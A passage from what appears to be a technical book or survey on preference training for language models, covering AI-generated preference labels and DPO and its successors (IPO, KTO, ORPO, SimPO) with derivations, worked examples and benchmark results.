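PaLM 2 Large matched the human choice between summaries 78% of the time, while people in the original study agreed with each other 73 to 77% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the model, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human labeler had been confident. Agreement with the human choice fell to 74% for the next smaller model and 63% for the smallest. Yet evaluators still preferred a policy trained on the smallest model's labels to the supervised model 68% of the time.

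The paper estimates that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure assumes that the model reads each pair twice, with each reading using about 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. It is based on GPT-4's 2023 prices, although the labels in the experiment came from PaLM 2. The human figure applies Google Cloud's annotation rate to the 304 words a labeler would read. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up the work or training the labelers, so the elevenfold difference is a rough estimate.

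### UltraFeedback and self-rewarding models

Most university groups, unlike Anthropic and Google, could not afford to pay for human labels. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) identified the lack of suitable data as the main reason why open models rarely used preference training. Most public datasets from human labelers were small or confined to one task, such as summarisation.

The team, based mainly at Tsinghua University, gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, a program picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4, and collected their responses. GPT-4 then rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It rated all four together, which was meant to keep the standard consistent, and was given a definition of each score and told to explain its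 ratings. This produced about 256,000 rated responses and, from those, some 340,000 preference pairs, nearly three times as many as in Anthropic's helpfulness dataset.

A reward model trained only on these ratings predicted human choices in four other datasets 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 60.1% for the best earlier open model tested on all four. Adding human-labelled data raised this to 71.0%, so human labels were still useful. Cui and colleagues also used the reward model trained on both kinds of data to train a 13-billion-parameter chat model with PPO. The chat model's average win rate on three benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 53% to 70%.

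The team released the dataset, so other groups did not even have to pay for the GPT-4 calls. It soon became a standard source of preference pairs for open models, including Zephyr, an early success for direct preference optimization (DPO). In his lecture slides, Lambert says the dataset "kickstarted the DPO revolution".

GPT-4 was stronger than most of the models that learned from its ratings. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested whether a model could label its own responses instead. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of graded responses. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each out of five. The best and worst formed a preference pair for the next round of training. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, had risen from 10% to 20%, and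 its agreement with human rankings from 78.7% to 81.7%. Its responses had also more than doubled in length, which may account for part of the higher win rate. The model improved little at mathematics, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods of this kind do poorly there. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version in which a response's reward is the log-probability the model gives it. Training on that reward can make a model more consistent, but it adds no outside information about which answers are right.

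### Objections and replies

Critics' most general objection is that a policy trained on a model's labels inherits that model's biases. A chapter summary of Lambert's book, published by Manning, gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many pairs, but if a judge always favors longer responses, the reward model learns to reward length, and more labels from that judge won't correct it.

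Some biases in model labels have simple remedies. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, and the largest in 18%. They therefore showed the labeler every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Social prejudice has no such simple remedy, and they recommend that trained human experts remain the standard in medicine, law and employment. Defenders of model labels can reply that human labels are biased too. OpenAI's early labelers rewarded copied sentences, and Anthropic's rewarded evasion. People also often disagree with one another. When Cui and colleagues checked 400 pairs, three students agreed with each other 55 to 58% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them about 60% of the time, where chance would give 33%.

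A related worry is that a model judge favours writing like its own. This could affect UltraFeedback, since GPT-4 wrote some of the responses it rated. As a partial safeguard, the pool included strong and weak models from the same family, so that a given style would appear in both good and bad responses. The researchers also compared judges on their PPO-trained model. GPT-4 gave it an average win rate of 67%, close to the 64% from human evaluators, but GPT-4's figure was 11 points lower than theirs on one benchmark and 15 points higher on another. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet gave an average of 76%, so GPT-4 was not the only model judge to differ from the human evaluators. These comparisons do not measure how GPT-4 rates its own responses, and the paper acknowledges that model judges can favour certain styles.

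Using another company's model to label data can also create a legal problem. In 2023, OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. A company that used GPT-4 to label data for a rival assistant would have broken those terms, though it is less clear whether they bind someone who downloads a dataset that others made. Developers with a capable model of their own can avoid the problem, as Anthropic, Google and Meta did in the work described above. Others could use an open model if its licence allowed it. Llama 2's licence prohibited using its output to improve other language models, a restriction Meta lifted with Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

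Finally, someone still has to write the principles. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose theirs in an ad hoc way for research, and they say that a wider group of people should revise them. They argue that any assistant follows some set of principles, even if nobody has written them down. A reader can examine 16 written principles, but nobody can summarise what tens of thousands of private labels add up to. This is a good argument for openness, but the developer still decides what the principles say, and the wording affects how the model behaves. When the policy became too accusatory, the researchers reworded some principles and its tone improved. They also warn that without labelers, developers may deploy systems whose behaviour few people have observed.

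### How much human labelling remains

By 2026, according to the summary at Manning, the output of stronger models had largely replaced human-written responses in instruction tuning, but human data still mattered at the frontier of capability and for establishing correct answers. The summary describes AI feedback for preference labels as easier to start with but prone to systematic side effects, and it gives no figure for the share of labels that people still supply.

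The main attraction of AI labels is that the same money buys many more of them. Google's study ignored this by giving both sides the same pairs, but *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human and AI labels at equal cost, assuming $1.30 for each human-labelled example. AI data led at small budgets on every model and task. As spending rose, human data caught up on helpfulness but not on summarisation. The pattern held when the researchers varied the assumed price from $1.00 to $1.60.

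Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human and AI labels together and found no improvement over human labels alone. They suggested using far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then refining with human labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes newer work that follows the first suggestion, treating AI labels as plentiful but biased and correcting them with a small set of good human labels.

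## The case for dropping the reward model: direct preference optimization

AI labels made preference pairs cheaper, but Anthropic and Google still trained a reward model on them and then ran reinforcement learning against it. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford argued in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* that both steps are unnecessary, because a policy already defines a reward. Training makes some responses more likely than they were under the reference model and others less likely, and the size of that change works as a score. Once a developer has fitted those scores to the preference pairs, the policy is fully trained.

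DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective and Bradley-Terry model as RLHF, and differs only in how it reaches the optimum. It replaces PPO's training loop with a fixed set of preference pairs and a loss function that takes fewer than ten lines of code.

Other groups were also looking for alternatives to PPO that spring. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, sampled several responses to each prompt, fine-tuned the model on the one a reward model scored highest, then repeated the cycle. This let them load one model at a time. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, also used the worse responses. Their loss penalised the model for giving a worse response a higher average log-probability per token than a better one, and a second term trained it to imitate the best. In 100 human comparisons on Anthropic's dialogues, RRHF won 27, PPO won 25 and the rest were ties. Zhao, Joshi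 and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, came closest to DPO. Their loss pushed the log-probability of the preferred response above that of the rejected one by a fixed margin, and one version trained directly on human-labelled pairs with no reward model. Its summaries kept getting longer during training, so the team relied mainly on a second version, which sampled new responses and ranked them with a trained model. People preferred the second version's summaries to those of OpenAI's much larger PPO model 66% of the time, although the two did about equally well at equal length. Unlike Rafailov and colleagues, none of these groups derived its loss from the KL-penalised objective.

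### From the objective to the loss

For one prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy that will

maximise E[r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, and writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β) merges the two terms:

minimise E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)))]

The denominator is the reference model's probability for a response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products don't add up to 1 over all responses, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, Z(x), fixes that and gives a new policy:

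π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The term Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero, its minimum, only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Researchers knew this result well before DPO.

Suppose the reference model gives only two responses, A and B, each with probability 50%, and their rewards are 1.5 and 0.5. With β at 1, the factors are exp(1.5) = 4.48 and exp(0.5) = 1.65, so the best policy gives A with probability 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. With β at 0.1, the exponents are 15 and 5, and the probability of A rises above 99.99%.

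Real prompts have far more than two possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses that are 100 tokens long, and Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Nobody can compute this sum, and even estimating it takes a lot of compute, so the formula for π* had been of limited practical use.

Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

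r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β × log Z(x), so it cancels:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = sigmoid(β × log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β × log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

This expresses the probability of a label through the policy alone. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π* and penalising it for giving the observed labels a low probability yields the DPO loss:

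loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the model's score replaced by β times a log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues call this product the implicit reward.

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to

sigmoid(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w).

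At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. The weight approaches 1 for a pair that the policy ranks incorrectly by a wide margin, and 0 for a pair that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. When the researchers tried a simpler loss without this weight, the model could degenerate.

Without Z(x), DPO doesn't need a value model either. Rafailov and colleagues argue that PPO's updates can be very noisy without an estimate of this term. A value model provides one. OpenAI used a cruder estimate, shifting the rewards so that human-written responses averaged zero.

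How much memory DPO saves depends on the sizes of the models. It would have removed only 12 billion of the 362 billion parameters in the largest InstructGPT run, because OpenAI's reward and value models were small. When all four models are the same size, DPO removes half the parameters. Since the preference pairs don't change, a developer can also compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training, and then unload that model. At any size, DPO avoids generating responses during training, which is a slow part of PPO.

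### What the equivalence assumes

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, or its extension to rankings of more than two responses. The coefficient β must be positive, and the reference model must give every response a probability above zero, as language models do. The derivation also assumes the policy can be any probability distribution, but a real network can represent only some distributions, and training may not find the best of them.

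Writing the reward as a log-ratio does not restrict which preferences or best policies it can represent. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so reward functions that differ only in this way are interchangeable. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every group of interchangeable reward functions contains exactly one with the log-ratio form.

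The two methods agree if the preference pairs are enough to determine what people prefer among all possible responses. This is the weakest assumption in practice, and no dataset comes close to meeting it. A reward model learns from the same few pairs, but PPO then uses it to score new responses from the policy, so its predictions about unlabelled text influence training. Those predictions may be wrong, as the overoptimised policies at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. DPO has no such predictions to use, because it is an offline method whose loss covers only the responses in the dataset.

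Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference model and having people label them. For public datasets, which mostly contain other models' responses, they suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses so that it assigns them a reasonable probability. A developer can also run DPO in rounds, sampling new pairs from the latest policy each time, as Yuan, Pang and colleagues did in their self-rewarding experiments.

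### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 relative to the reference model and lowered that of the rejected answer by 1. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The two log-probability changes differ by 3, and multiplying by β gives 0.3. The loss is therefore −log sigmoid(0.3) = 0.554, down from −log sigmoid(0) = 0.693 at the start, when the policy and the reference model were identical.

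Now suppose the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers fall by 2 and 5, respectively. The difference is still 3, so the loss is still 0.554. But the preferred answer has kept only 14% of its original probability, and the rejected one less than 1%. The lost probability has gone to other responses, and the loss for this pair is the same whether those are good or bad.

A fall in a response's probability is sometimes correct. Under the formula for π*, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β × log Z(x), a kind of average reward over the reference model's responses. If both answers in a pair are poor, both should become less likely. But the pair gives no information about which other answers should gain the probability they lose.

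In 2024, several groups noticed that preferred answers can lose probability during DPO training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement and investigated where the probability goes. They fine-tuned three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt of this kind. When "No" was the preferred answer and "Never" the rejected one, the probability of "No" in the smallest model dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised that of "No" and "Never". When "Yes" was preferred to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes" in lower case.

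Earlier papers had attributed the effect to long responses, large numbers of training examples, models too small for the task, or the supervised stage before DPO. These can hardly be the whole explanation, because the effect appeared with a single prompt and one-word answers, and in base models that had skipped the supervised stage.

Razin and colleagues use a language model's token vectors to explain how DPO can make an unintended response more likely. To choose the next token, the model computes a vector from the text so far and gives higher scores to tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction. A DPO update moves the computed vector along the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. In a made-up two-dimensional example, the first number stands for negation and the second for emphasis. The preferred token "No" is at (2, 1), the rejected token "Never" is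 at (2, 2), and "Yes" is at (−2, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1), so the negation they share cancels out. A step in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, but leaves "Yes" unchanged. "Yes" therefore gains on both. In a real model, training also changes the token vectors, which complicates the result.

For longer responses, the analysis leads to a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the vectors that the model computes at each position of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then

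CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w,

where the dot is the inner product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way. The team trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, with each group at a different level of the score. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses lost probability, and in the lowest group they gained. The number of edits that separate the two texts, which an earlier paper had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the effect.

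In the most worrying result, DPO training meant to make models refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of responses to unsafe requests, then ran DPO with refusals as the preferred answers. Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, much like "No" and "Never". On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training included no competing goal of helpfulness that could explain the drop.

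Two remedies worked in this experiment. One, which several earlier papers had proposed, adds a supervised term to the loss:

loss = DPO loss − λ × log π(y_w | x)

The extra term, with weight λ, increases whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely, so it distinguishes the two cases in the worked example. Adding it prevented the drop in refusals. The other remedy, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but beyond that refusals fell again. Discarding 85% of a dataset is practical when one model writes the responses and another labels them, but much less so when people do the labelling. The problem did not occur when DPO was run on a separate set of human-labelled responses from a wide range of models.

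*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred responses lose probability on held-out pairs as well as training pairs. This loss is probably harmless much of the time. As Razin and colleagues point out, developers have used DPO to make models better at following instructions in general, which would be hard to explain if the lost probability usually went to bad answers. The danger is greatest when the two responses in a pair are nearly alike and the few bad alternatives matter a lot, as in training a model to refuse.

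### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, they trained GPT-2 Large to continue the opening words of film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure exactly how much reward each method earned for a given divergence from the reference model. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs in each set. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence. It even did better than a version of PPO with direct access to the classifier. Since DPO and PPO have the same objective, this is evidence that DPO optimised it more efficiently, at least on a small and simple task.

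The second task was summarizing Reddit posts, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, and the human labels that Stiennon and colleagues had collected at OpenAI. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, with each method at its best sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the generated text is. At higher temperatures, PPO's summaries could become as poor as those of GPT-J without any fine-tuning, while DPO's got worse by much less. The researchers had barely tuned β for DPO.

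People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 favoured DPO 54% of the time when prompted to look for a summary that was both informative and concise, but only 47% when the prompt left out conciseness. The team used the first prompt for its main results because GPT-4's verdicts were then closer to people's. In the same study, people chose PPO's summaries over those of the supervised starting model only 57% of the time, so PPO had improved little on it. Other groups later ran controlled comparisons to see whether a better-tuned PPO would win.

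The researchers tested both policies on unfamiliar text by having them summarize news articles. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. Neither policy did well, but DPO still outperformed PPO, even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts.

The evidence from the third task, dialogue, is the weakest. It used Pythia-2.8B, an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters, and Anthropic's 170,000 helpful and harmless dialogues. The team did not train its own PPO model for this task. It tried a publicly available one but could not find a prompt or temperature at which that model beat the Pythia base model. As a substitute for PPO, the team sampled 128 responses to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this method, which requires far too much computation for everyday use.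 Among the methods that were practical to run, only DPO produced responses that GPT-4 preferred to the ones people had chosen in Anthropic's data.

Rafailov and colleagues listed several open questions, including whether DPO would work on much larger models and what overoptimisation looks like without a separate reward model. They had seen performance decline slightly late in the dialogue runs and wondered whether this was overoptimisation. Within months, developers of open models began to answer the question about size.

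### Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Llama 3

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Hugging Face. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations that GPT-3.5 had generated, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they paired the response that GPT-4 had rated highest with a random one of the other three. They chose DPO over PPO because it "requires no human annotation and no sampling". Only the lack of sampling is an advantage of DPO itself, since GPT-4 had replaced the human annotators and Cui and colleagues had already used the same labels with PPO.

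A training run took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which was ten times larger and trained on a great deal of human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Zephyr's win rate was 90.6%, slightly below Llama 2's 92.7%. Zephyr had a newer base model, however, and GPT-4 had labelled its training data as well as judging the results. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its output. They did not train or test Zephyr for safety.

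A smaller experiment isolates the effect of DPO better, because all four versions started from Mistral 7B:

| Training | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then more of it on the best UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Training the model to imitate the best responses made it worse, but it improved when it learned from the contrast between better and worse ones. The paper describes the gain from DPO as large on both tests, but the gain on AlpacaEval was 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. Without the supervised stage, DPO did not teach the model the format of a chat.

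Tunstall and colleagues noticed that after one pass through the data, the model ranked every training pair correctly, which is normally a sign of overfitting. Two more passes still improved its benchmark scores. But longer DPO training lowered the scores of a model that had already trained on the supervised data more than once.

A month later, the Allen Institute for AI applied Zephyr's recipe to Llama 2. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the Tülu 2 models, says the team chose DPO "due to the simplicity of its implementation". To the team's surprise, settings that suited a 7-billion-parameter model also gave stable training at 70 billion parameters, the largest size at which anyone had reported using DPO. That run took about seven days on a 512-core cluster of Google's TPU processors. Each cell in the table below gives the score before and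 after DPO.

| Model size | AlpacaEval win rate | TydiQA (questions in several languages) | Average over seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9 → 85.1 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 54.7 → 56.3 |
| 13 billion | 78.9 → 89.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 61.5 → 61.6 |
| 70 billion | 86.6 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

According to the paper's introduction, DPO improved open-ended writing "without degrading model capabilities". This is roughly true for the knowledge and coding tests, but the largest model lost a third of its TydiQA score. DPO evidently did not eliminate the alignment tax that OpenAI had seen with PPO.

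Hugging Face and the Allen Institute wanted a method that was easy to run. Meta had the resources to run PPO and had used reinforcement learning for Llama 2's chat models, so its choice of DPO for Llama 3 in 2024 is stronger evidence for the method. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, Meta also tried PPO, but DPO gave it better results and took less compute on its large models. The survey gives no figures for either claim.

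By the end of 2024, developers were using reinforcement learning again, alongside DPO. At 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, *Tulu 3* (2024) lists a supervised model, then a DPO model, then a final model that the Allen Institute produced by reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check.

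## The case for dropping the reference model and the paired data

DPO removed the reward model but still required preference pairs, a supervised stage to prepare the starting model, and a frozen copy of that model as a reference. Between October 2023 and May 2024, four research groups argued that developers could do without one or more of these, or that DPO's loss had a flaw. Their methods all train on a fixed dataset, as DPO does, and differ mainly in the loss.

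### IPO and near-certain labels

DPO, like RLHF, assumes that a score for each response can stand in for people's preferences between responses. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when the Bradley-Terry model holds, both methods in effect maximise the log-odds of a response being preferred, log(p / (1 − p)), minus the KL penalty. Log-odds grow without limit as p approaches 1, so raising a response's chance of being preferred from 99% to 99.33% increases them as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

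If people always prefer A to B, the two scores must differ by infinity. No KL penalty can offset an infinite difference, so the best policy never produces B, whatever the value of β. Real preferences are seldom that certain, but small samples make them look certain. If 80% of people would choose A, three labelers will all choose A about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and most pairs in these datasets have only one label.

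RLHF suffers less from this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. Azar and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, argued that DPO loses this protection along with the reward model. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the preference probability itself instead of its log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. The loss is

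loss = [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) − 1/(2β)]²

The first two terms form the same gap between log-ratios that DPO uses. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, while IPO's is lowest when the gap equals 1/(2β).

For example, suppose the reference model gives only A and B, each half the time, and people always prefer A. Against a random response from the model, A wins 75% of the time, counting A against itself as half a win, and B wins 25%. Dividing the difference, 0.5, by β gives the target, 1/(2β). With β at 0.1, the target is 5, so A becomes exp(5) ≈ 148 times as likely as B, a probability of 99.3%. With β at 1, the target is 0.5 and A's probability is 62%. The best policy under DPO would give A 100% in both cases.

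Azar and colleagues tested IPO on simple bandit problems, and other researchers have since pointed out limits to a fixed target. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), giving every pair the same target weakens the training signal from pairs where one answer is clearly better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the target is relative to the reference model. If that model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 6 higher than the preferred one, a policy that meets a target of 5 exactly still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Both answers can therefore become less likely, as they can under DPO.

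### KTO: responses judged one at a time

A user who clicks thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer labels that answer without comparing it with another. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), from Stanford and the company Contextual AI, argued in *KTO* that such labels are cheaper, faster to collect and more plentiful than comparisons. They expected the extra volume to make up for the weaker signal.

The name Kahneman-Tversky optimization refers to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under uncertainty. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. KTO applies this to the log-ratio r = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)):

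loss for a good response = λ_D × [1 − sigmoid(β × (r − z))]

loss for a bad response = λ_U × [1 − sigmoid(β × (z − r))]

The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default, and developers can change them when one kind of label is much more common. The reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of a good response by 5. If z is 0, the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38. But if the policy has moved so far from the reference model overall that z is also 5, the loss is back at 0.5, so the policy has to raise the probability of good responses in particular to reduce the loss.

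Sampling from the policy to measure z would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt with a response to a different prompt in the same batch and average the log-ratios. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased. The sigmoid flattens at both ends, so responses with extreme log-ratios hardly affect training. This protects the model from mislabelled examples but may also stop it from learning from difficult ones.

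The team tested KTO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters by splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. After a supervised stage, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size, as judged by GPT-4. The difference was larger in mathematics, where KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and DPO scored 40.0%. Both methods started from Zephyr's supervised model and trained on UltraFeedback. When KTO used only one response from each pair, which halved the data, it still scored 50.0%.

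An experiment with Llama 7B tested whether KTO was still relying on the pairs by discarding up to 90% of the good responses and giving the remaining ones more weight. KTO still beat DPO. The largest Llama models also did about as well with KTO alone as with a supervised stage first, whereas models trained with DPO without that stage rambled and invented whole conversations. Even so, the KTO paper concludes that no single loss is best in every setting.

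### ORPO: one stage instead of two

KTO keeps the reference model, but *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) removes it and merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning. The team, at the South Korean university KAIST, had fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogues and found that the rejected responses became more likely too, at a similar rate. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the right kind of text, but nothing in its loss lowers the probability of a worse response of the same kind. The team therefore concluded that a small penalty on rejected responses during supervised fine-tuning would be enough.

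Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) first converts a response's average log-probability per token into a single probability, P = exp(average). The odds are P / (1 − P), and the loss is

loss = −log P(y_w | x) − λ × log sigmoid(log(odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x)))

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response. Suppose the preferred response has an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and the rejected one −0.8. The corresponding probabilities are 0.37 and 0.45, the odds are 0.58 and 0.82, and the log of the odds ratio is −0.34. The supervised term is then 1.0. The second term is 0.88 before weighting and 0.09 after multiplying by λ = 0.1, the value used for Mistral 7B, so the supervised term accounts for most of the loss.

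Hong and colleagues chose an odds ratio over a probability ratio because a probability ratio requires a more extreme contrast between the two responses before the loss becomes small. They argued that this suppresses the rejected response's tokens too strongly in a model that is still learning the task. Removing the reference model also halves the number of forward passes per batch compared with DPO, which runs both responses through two models.

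In the main experiment, the team trained Mistral 7B with ORPO for a single pass on UltraFeedback. The better of two versions, which used a cleaned copy of the dataset, scored 7.32 on MT-Bench, compared with Zephyr's 7.34. On AlpacaEval 2, a harder successor to AlpacaEval, it won 12.2% of comparisons and Zephyr won 11.0%, each with a standard error of about one point. These results are better evidence that one training stage can match two than that ORPO surpasses Zephyr, as the paper claims. Llama 2 7B trained with ORPO won 9.4% on the same benchmark, compared with 7.7% for Meta's 13-billion-parameter chat model.

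The comparison with DPO on the same base model is less informative. When Hong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, the output was too poor to evaluate. The Allen Institute had used DPO successfully on Llama 2 at three sizes, so the problem was probably with this particular run.

### SimPO: the average log-probability as the reward

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also removed the reference model but kept a separate supervised stage. They objected that DPO's implicit reward compares the policy with the reference model, even though only the policy generates text after training. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, they found that the policy gave the preferred response a lower average log-probability than the rejected one in almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

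Simple preference optimization (SimPO) uses that average as the reward. With |y| for the number of tokens in a response, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid((β / |y_w|) × log π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) × log π(y_l | x) − γ)

Here β only scales the rewards, since there is no KL penalty. The target margin γ is the amount by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the paper's settings for its Llama 3 base model, the two answers from the ORPO example get rewards of 2 × (−1.0) = −2.0 for the preferred answer and 2 × (−0.8) = −1.6 for the other. The preferred answer is 0.4 behind and should be 1 ahead, so the sigmoid's input is −1.4 and the loss is 1.62. If training reversed the two averages, the loss would fall to 1.04, and it would keep falling as the gap grew, even past the margin.

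Dividing by length can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and a total log-probability of −100, while the rejected one has 200 tokens and a total of −160. The preferred answer has the higher total, but the rejected one has the higher average per token (−0.8 against −1). Under a loss based on totals, this pair would already count as correctly ranked, while SimPO's loss still pushes the preferred answer up.

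With the lengths swapped, the totals become −200 for the preferred answer and −80 for the rejected one. If the rejected answer's log-probability doesn't change, the preferred answer's must rise from −1.0 to −0.4 per token for the totals to match, but only to −0.8 for the averages to match. A loss based on totals therefore makes the tokens of long answers far too likely, and the model starts to write long, repetitive text. In DPO, the reference model's total also falls with length, which partly cancels the effect.

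Removing the division by response length hurt SimPO more than removing the margin. On a Mistral 7B model, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 16.8% without the margin and to 11.9% without the division, below DPO's 15.1%. As Meng and colleagues raised the margin, γ, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell, and the preferred responses became less likely.

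### AlpacaEval 2 and what it rewarded

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 requests from five datasets. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer to each request with one it wrote itself, and the raw score is the share of comparisons the model wins. Because model judges tend to prefer longer answers, the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would have won if the answers had been equally long. The estimate comes from a regression fitted to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one factor.

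Correcting for length can reverse a ranking. Llama 3 70B Instruct had a higher raw win rate than Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 33.2% against 29.1%, but its answers were more than a third longer. After the correction, Claude led 40.5% to 34.4%. Arena-Hard, a similar test with 500 technical requests, did not correct for length. In one setting, a model trained with a loss called contrastive preference optimization slightly outscored the SimPO model on that test, but Meng and colleagues found that its answers were 50% longer on average.

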